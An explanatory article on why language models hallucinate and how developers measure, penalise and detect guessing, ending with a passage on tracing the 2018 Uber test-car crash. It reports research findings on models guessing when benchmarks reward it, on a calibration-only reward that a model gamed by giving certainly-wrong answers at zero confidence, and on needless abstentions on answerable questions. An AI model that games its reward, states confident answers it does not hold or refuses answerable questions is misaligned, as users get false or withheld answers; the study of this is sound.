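err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of the N training examples that are the only one for their question, and m is the smallest number of false answers to any question. With s = 0.20, m = 364, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the floor is about 18%. With one million examples it is under 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing. The floor is also close to the best possible, as they describe an efficient method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about s.

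The result depends on the assumption that users ask about the same people as often as the training text mentions them. A genealogist's questions would probably be harder, because they are more often about obscure people.

Missing facts are only one source of errors. DeepSeek-V3 also gave 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contains everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to mistakes in the training text and to prompts unlike anything in it, such as one asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

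### The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. In one proof, they number all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the "true" answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on, which makes every model wrong on at least one input.

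Another proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a language model always answered yes or no and was wrong in only finitely many cases. A programmer could then correct those cases with a lookup table and get a program that is always right, which Turing proved impossible. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

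Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates: it could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. The proofs do not rule this out, because they do not let the model abstain. In the halting proof the model can only answer yes or no, and in the other proof "I don't know" counts as wrong. Mohsin and colleagues themselves say that refusing a halting question reveals incompleteness, while hallucination results from trying to answer it.

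So the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must give a false answer when it could abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%.

However, the database with a calculator would be useless for most of what people ask chatbots. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a trade-off that seems more relevant in practice. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This resembles the trade-off between risk and coverage. Greater knowledge does not always make it easier to determine when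 a model should abstain. As OpenAI points out, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers turn the base model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. This stage could teach the model to abstain, since it no longer has to imitate the training text. But developers also want good results on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

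If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, it would score 10 points more on average than a model that abstains, but it would also make an average of 3,640 false statements, which the score does not penalize. Giving the chatbot a search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the search fails.

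Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and software repair. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much this kind of grading can hide. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

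| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Share of attempted answers that were right | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers. A penalty of only about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was wrong more often than right, so with a penalty of 1 or 3 it would have scored better by abstaining every time. Neither model was answering under these penalties, so the negative scores do not measure how well either could follow them. Because the models also differ in other ways,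 the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention.

### A penalty that matches the threshold

To stop rewarding guesses, a test can subtract k points for a wrong answer and give zero for "I don't know". Answering with confidence p then earns p − (1 − p)k on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the test should set

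k = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the chatbot should give it. An answer with 70% confidence earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so the chatbot should abstain. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula yields 3.) This is Chow's rule written as a test score. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and a wrong answer loses four, the same ratio as in the trivia game.

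School exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold and the penalty in the question. They call such tests "open-rubric" in the *Nature* version. If the rule is hidden, a higher penalty favors more cautious models, so the ranking depends on a choice that developers may dispute. If the rule is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and declining otherwise. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the error rates.

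They also want these rules in the main benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence while most of the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing. This claim is about how companies behave and is harder to prove than the arithmetic. Benchmark scores influence models indirectly, because developers choose training methods and models with the scores in mind.

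Stating the penalty does not guarantee that a model will act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports tests in which models had to state their confidence and then choose between answering and abstaining, with a stated penalty for errors. They kept answering even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice, and their avoidable losses grew as the penalty rose. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. Such instructions are more likely to work if developers also train the model on questions scored this way. *I-CALM* (2026) instead leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs in the prompt, together with appeals to humility and truthfulness. A company using somebody else's model may be able to do only this.

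Very high penalties are a harder test of the same ability. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deducts 100 points for an error, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 100/101, or about 99%. As with drug doses, a threshold that high leaves little room for error in the model's estimate of its own confidence.

### Needless refusals and the appeal of confident answers

A chatbot that has learned to abstain may do it too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small test in which two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were told to abstain when evidence was missing. With that instruction, neither model hallucinated, but both abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered.

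Penalty scoring already discourages excessive abstention, provided the test includes questions that the model can answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that abstains when it is 90% confident gives up an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. The problem comes from tests where abstaining is always right. The same study also used 100 questions with no supporting evidence and counted every answer as a failure, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Such a test is a reasonable way to check whether a model obeys an instruction, but training for that score alone would produce a useless chatbot.

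Another objection is that people may prefer the guess. Many developers train chatbots on human raters' comparisons of answers. A rater who cannot check a birthday may well choose "30 September" over "I don't know", and training on that choice would reward the guess just as a benchmark does. Mohsin and colleagues link training on human feedback to overconfidence, though Kalai and colleagues note that such training has also reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

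Customers can also prefer a chatbot that guesses. One that abstains on half of a set of hard questions may seem worse than one that answers them all, at least to someone who never learns which answers were false. New benchmark rules would not change this. A company may have to accept that some customers will be dissatisfied, or sell the chatbot to people who suffer the consequences of its errors and therefore want it to be careful.

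Allowing less specific answers would remove some of the conflict. If a model has low confidence in any exact date but 90% confidence in the season, "sometime in autumn" is more useful than "I don't know" and meets a threshold of 0.75. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the chatbot should give the most useful response in which it has enough confidence. Such answers are harder to grade, because a test that recognises only right, wrong and "I don't know" has no category for an answer that is correct but vague.

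### Training with a reward for calibration

Training can create the same incentive. Many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a question many times, and training makes the attempts that get a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

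Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model output an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure first used for weather forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns only −0.01.

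If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The average score is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.20.

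The reward needs both parts. With the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model that way, its accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score can cause a similar problem, because the penalty for confident errors has no limit. In a toy task of predicting random draws, the model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier term kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score did not cause this behavior, but the model did slightly worse than with the Brier term.

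For the main experiment, the researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, so 0 is perfect.

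| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. After training with the usual reward, the model nearly always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. Prompting that model to first analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the changed reward. When the training data consisted of mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, again with nearly the same accuracy.

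The results give weaker support to the claim that the usual reward damages calibration. Training with that reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, though the base model's stated confidences were very poor to begin with. It worsened calibration on the six other datasets, but when Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, calibration on those six was almost unchanged.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with training that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. This teaches the model to answer only when its confidence is above 50%, and the threshold can't be changed after training. RLCR lets a developer set the threshold later, so the same model could use 75% for trivia and 99% for drug doses. The model trained to abstain had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, but the test did not allow abstaining, which it had been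 trained to do. Damani and colleagues also warn that rewarding abstention can stop a model from attempting hard questions and therefore from learning to solve them.

RLCR does much worse on unfamiliar material. Its calibration error on the six other sets was seven times its error on HotpotQA, and a separate model trained to predict whether answers were right did nearly as well on those six sets, with an error of 0.24. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Luck also affected the averages. The model trained with the usual reward looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions because it always claimed 85% to 100% confidence and happened to get about 90% of them right.

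## Detecting that a language model does not know

Training with RLCR made a model's confidence more accurate, but the improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar questions, and many companies use models they cannot retrain. For both reasons, developers also look for warning signs while a model is answering. Anyone can read the text of an answer, and some providers also supply the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Only someone who runs the model can record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

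### Stated confidence and expressions of doubt

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence. A developer adds "Give the probability that your answer is right" to the prompt and compares the number with a threshold. This takes only a few extra words of output and works with any chatbot, but the estimates are often poor. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed badly or did not carry over to new kinds of question. It also cites one in which further training improved it, and another in which larger models were better calibrated when prompted in the right way. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with the usual reward nearly always stated at least 90%, so a threshold of 75% would have stopped almost none of its answers.

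Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives developers more text to examine. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 400 school mathematics problems, removed information from a copy of each, and compared the reasoning that four models produced on the two versions. They found 102 phrases typical of the unsolvable versions, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens (words or parts of words), their monitor calculates how many of these phrases have appeared per token so far. It stops the model when this rate exceeds a threshold set by conformal calibration on solvable problems. The threshold can be set, for example, so that the monitor should interrupt at most 5% of solvable problems similar to those used for calibration.

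The developer doesn't need examples of bad questions from the new field, which is useful because nobody can list every way users leave out information. But the monitor counts signs of hesitation, so it can't detect when a model invents the missing number without showing any.

### Token probabilities

The probability of an exact answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. Developers often take the geometric mean per token instead, so that answers do not score lower just for being long. The model has already computed the token probabilities, so where the provider supplies them, this measure takes almost no extra computation.

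A model's mean token probability can be high even when its answer is a guess. Suppose a model answers with a surname of five tokens. It gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.99, because few surnames begin with that first token. The whole surname has a probability of about 0.19, but the geometric mean per token is 0.72. The probability of a single wording can also understate the model's confidence in an answer. If the model gives 30% each to "3 July", "July 3" and "the third of July", it has given that date 90% in total.

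Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, avoided both problems by looking only at the first token of the response. They took the raw score (before softmax turns it into a probability) of the most likely token that doesn't begin an abstention, and subtracted the raw score of the most likely token that does, such as "Unsure". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, the small model Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the most likely first token of an answer was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the most likely first token of an abstention.

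In tests of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, the first token was a very good guide to whether a model would abstain but a weaker guide to whether it should. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. However, the margin was positive, favoring an answer, on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

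### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer who sees only text can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much they disagree in meaning. A second model compares the answers and groups any two that imply each other, so "3 July" and "July 3" go together. If a share p_i of the answers has meaning i, the semantic entropy is

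H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

Suppose a chatbot answers "When did the university open its lakeside campus?" ten times. Seven answers give 1998 in various wordings, two give 2003, and one states that the university has no such campus. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, nine against one would give 0.33, and ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. With a threshold of 0.6, the chatbot would abstain here and answer after a nine-to-one split. If the developer counted wordings instead of meanings, ten answers that all gave 1998 in different words would also reach 2.30.

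The method would have detected that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing Adam Kalai's birthday, because its three different dates have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. But generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and sorting them by meaning can take up to 45 comparisons. Ten answers may also be too few. If 10% of the model's answers have a different meaning from the rest, a sample of ten will include none of them 35% of the time (0.9^10).

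A more serious problem is that semantic entropy misses errors the model makes consistently. Suppose the chatbot gives 1998 all ten times and the campus does not exist. All ten answers have the same meaning, so p = 1 and, since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero, the same as for a fact that the model has learned perfectly. This can happen when the training text repeats a misconception, or when a name in the question is strongly associated with one answer. Taking more samples does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Entropy can also be high when the model knows the answer. "Name a river in France" has many right answers, so a model that knows them all may give a different one each time.

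### Internal activations

A developer can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a question is answerable. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes almost no computing time, but the developer needs the model's weights and a set of questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

Nguyen and colleagues used activations to study why models answer when they should abstain. The components in each layer of a language model add their outputs to a running total that determines the next token, so the margin between answering and abstaining is approximately the sum of their contributions. The researchers gave each component an adjustable gate, tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and then applied pressure to open or close them all. The components whose gates resisted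 this pressure made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%.

Within this group, components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the earlier effect. A small classifier trained on the activations of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin did. It also reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5, and the gains carried over to question sets it was not trained on. The activations therefore contained information about whether to answer that the model's choice of first token did not reflect.

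Another option is to change the model's activations. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built 64 pairs of questions for each of three reasons to abstain: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. In one pair, the ambiguous question was when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and the clear one was when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. They subtracted the average activations for the clear questions from those for the ambiguous ones, and added the resulting direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B as it ran.

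Pushing the model's activations toward abstention in some middle layers made it abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about fictional things, but also on questions it should have answered. The directions for the three reasons to abstain overlapped, so using one to get more "I don't know" responses might also produce more refusals on safety grounds. Monitoring the activations seems more promising than changing them, because a monitor has to distinguish questions the model should answer from those it shouldn't, while a uniform push makes the model more cautious about both.

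Xie and colleagues argue that probes depend on examples of unanswerable questions, which may not resemble the ones users later ask. The results on unseen question sets are some evidence against this concern, but those sets were also research datasets.

### Checking an answer against evidence

Many chatbots receive documents along with the question, either from a search or from a company's own files. A developer can then check whether the documents support the answer. One common method uses a separate model to score whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question.

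A model can also ignore the documents and answer from memory. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who runs P&G, with passages that describe the company's products but never name its chief executive. The paper's test replaces the names in the question and passages with invented ones, repeats the question, and translates the new answer back to the original names. If the passages name the executive, the translated answer should match the original. A model that answered from its memory of P&G has no memory of the invented company, so its answers should stop matching. The test uses three such substitutions and accepts the original answer if at least 60% of the translated answers match it, which means at least two of the three.

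The table gives their results for GPT-5.1. In FaithEval, the passages do not justify an answer and abstaining counts as correct, while nearly all the questions in MIRAGE have an answer.

| Method | Abstained on FaithEval | Abstained on MIRAGE | Accuracy on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5.1% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 16.4% | 1.8% | 92.5% |
| Prompt that encourages abstaining | 38.7% | 5.8% | 85.9% |
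| Score for sufficient evidence | 70.7% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| Name substitution | 70.1% | 0.5% | 93.0% |

Agreement detected few of the FaithEval failures, which suggests that the blind spot matters in practice. The sufficiency score detected far more, but it also rejected half of the questions in MIRAGE. Name substitution did well on both sets but required three extra runs of the model. These results come from its inventors, and the method suits questions built around names better than questions such as how a medicine works. It also cannot establish whether a document is true. If a passage clearly states a false date for a real event, a model that copies the date should pass.

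### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Most chatbots run without such monitors, so it matters how often they abstain on their own. AbstentionBench tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some questions have no known answer, and others contain a false premise, depend on opinion, have an answer that changed after training, or leave out necessary information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kg, without giving the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in existing problems.

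The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of the responses that people checked. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from near zero on a set of medical questions with missing details to nearly perfect on a set of known unknowns. Increasing the size of Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

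To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, where the training had improved their accuracy on solvable problems. They often made up information missing from the question, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but gave a definite final answer.

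A likely cause is the usual reward, which gives no credit for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published copies of it from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The evidence that thinking for longer does harm is less clear. Raising the token limit of one reasoning model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 increased its accuracy while its abstention stayed flat or fell, but o1 gave mixed results. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without greatly increasing needless abstentions. All these models are now old, and developers may have trained later ones specifically to abstain.

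### Invented concepts as a proxy for rare ones

Testing a model on obscure facts is hard because the tester has to know the right answers. *PHANTOMBENCH* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about things that do not exist, so any description of them counts as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and terms to make new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and removed any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. This left 62,411 concepts. They tested 21 models, six on the full set and the others on parts of it.

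The wording of the question made a large difference. The table shows how often some of the models failed to abstain on a sample of invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
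| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |

GPT-OSS and Gemini usually answered that a term did not exist when asked directly, but often explained it when the question assumed it existed. A developer could use this by first prompting the chatbot with the direct question, though that would add a step and would not have helped much with Gemma.

GPT-OSS hallucinated less with more reasoning, which seems to conflict with the results for s1.1. But at the medium setting it often ran out of tokens before answering, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished responses. If it was more likely to run out on questions it would have got wrong, the true improvement is smaller.

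Specialist training did not reliably help either. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it was based on. But the legal model SaulLM hallucinated more than its base model on legal terms, at 90% compared with 64%.

Invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones only if models treat the two alike. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts (at most 15 appearances in the text collection) and 0.322 with those on common concepts (at least 500). This is good evidence that a model that guesses about invented concepts will also tend to guess about rare ones. It does not give the error rate on rare concepts, since some of those guesses will be right.

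Some of the invented terms are also debatable, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model could sensibly explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug, but PhantomBench would count that as a hallucination.

### How often leading models guess

For current models, the most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The net score runs from −100 to 100. By the penalty formula in the previous section, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

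The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer. A rate of 69% therefore does not mean that 69% of the model's answers are false.

The scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November 2026 show why the distinction matters. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The other figures below are calculated from these and are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

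| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Share of right and wrong answers that were wrong | 7% | 24% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses about half a point, the two models score the same. With a penalty of three points, which matches a confidence threshold of 75%, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, though either might answer differently if told the penalty.

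A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. In September 2026, on an earlier set of questions, the lowest rate listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

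Models have improved on this test. In the original paper, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The current version is harder for most models because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Models can also guess less without losing knowledge. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at their highest settings, with no drop in accuracy. Models may have seen the public questions during training, but across 86 models the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points.

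### What to output instead of a guess

After a monitor raises an alarm, the chatbot still has to respond, and a plain "I don't know" is the response least likely to introduce new errors. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related things. In 11 of the 64, at least some of that information was false. A chatbot does not protect its user if it declines to describe an invented disease but then makes false claims about a similar real one. However, a plain "I don't know" gives the user no useful information, and some of the models that abstained most on invented concepts also abstained more on common ones.

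A qualified answer can be more useful if it identifies the part in doubt. "I can't find any record of a lakeside campus" shows the user what to check. "The opening date of the lakeside campus is not known" sounds just as cautious but confirms the user's false belief that the campus exists. Jung and Gonen treat answers that describe something as unknown as a separate category of abstention. These answers were more common for well-known concepts, where they are often appropriate. General warnings such as "please verify this" probably help less, because participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study were bad at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones.

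If the user has left something out, the chatbot should ask. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the US state. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without a search tool, the models abstained or asked for clarification on only 27.7% of the questions with missing or ambiguous context. They correctly answered 73.8% of similar questions that included the missing detail. This suggests that one short question could often replace a guess with a good answer, although the evidence comes from comparing two sets of questions. Real users also may not know which details matter, and many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out symptoms.

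Search helps most when an answer exists but the model has not learned it. In the same tests, a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that drop, and correct abstention among the other eight fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%. The tool also roughly doubled the computation needed for each correct response.

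Whether a search helps a chatbot abstain depends on what it finds. No document can settle which Georgia the user meant, but a search may well return one that mentions either place and prompts an answer. When a user asks about something that does not exist, an empty result is a useful sign, and Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstained correctly after a web search found nothing. Xie and colleagues similarly found that models abstained more when the retrieved text included evidence against an answer. But as they allowed o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept getting worse. A developer should probably limit the number of searches and have the chatbot ask about missing details before it starts searching.

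## Tracing how self-driving cars failed in situations they misread

Anyone can check a chatbot's invented campus in the text it wrote, but a self-driving car's mistake is a movement, so investigators have to work backwards through recorded data to find where it began. Official records are detailed enough to trace the mistake, at least partly, in two crashes and two recalls: Uber's fatal test drive in 2018, the Cruise crash in 2023, and Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

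### The chain from sensing to fallback

Driving software usually works in stages, and each stage depends on the output of earlier ones.

1. Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings.
2. Recognition: the software groups these measurements into objects, gives each a label such as "pedestrian", and tracks its position and speed.
3. Prediction: the software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
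4. Choice of action: the software plans a path and a speed that keep the car clear of those predicted positions.
5. Fallback: if a part fails, a collision happens or no normal plan is safe, the car switches to a simpler behaviour, such as pulling over.

Engineers often call the second stage perception and the fourth planning. A stored map also supplies information such as where the lanes are.

A failure begins at the first stage that gives a wrong output even though its input was good enough. Later stages can still prevent harm. For example, a car that cannot classify the object ahead as a box or a child can brake in either case. It therefore helps to trace both where the error started and why no later stage prevented the harm.

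### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

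| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
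| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors worked, since radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The error began in recognition, where the system kept changing its label for her and never classified her as a pedestrian.

Whenever an object's label changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A tracker needs at least two positions to work out speed and direction, so with only one, the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software based its prediction on the usual goal for that kind of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

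A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about three seconds to cross a lane of that width. A tracker that kept her past positions could have estimated her sideways movement whatever the label was. The software could also predict that someone it consistently labelled as a pedestrian would cross, but the goals Uber assigned to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then applied Uber's rule for emergencies, defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. The rule suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the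 software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

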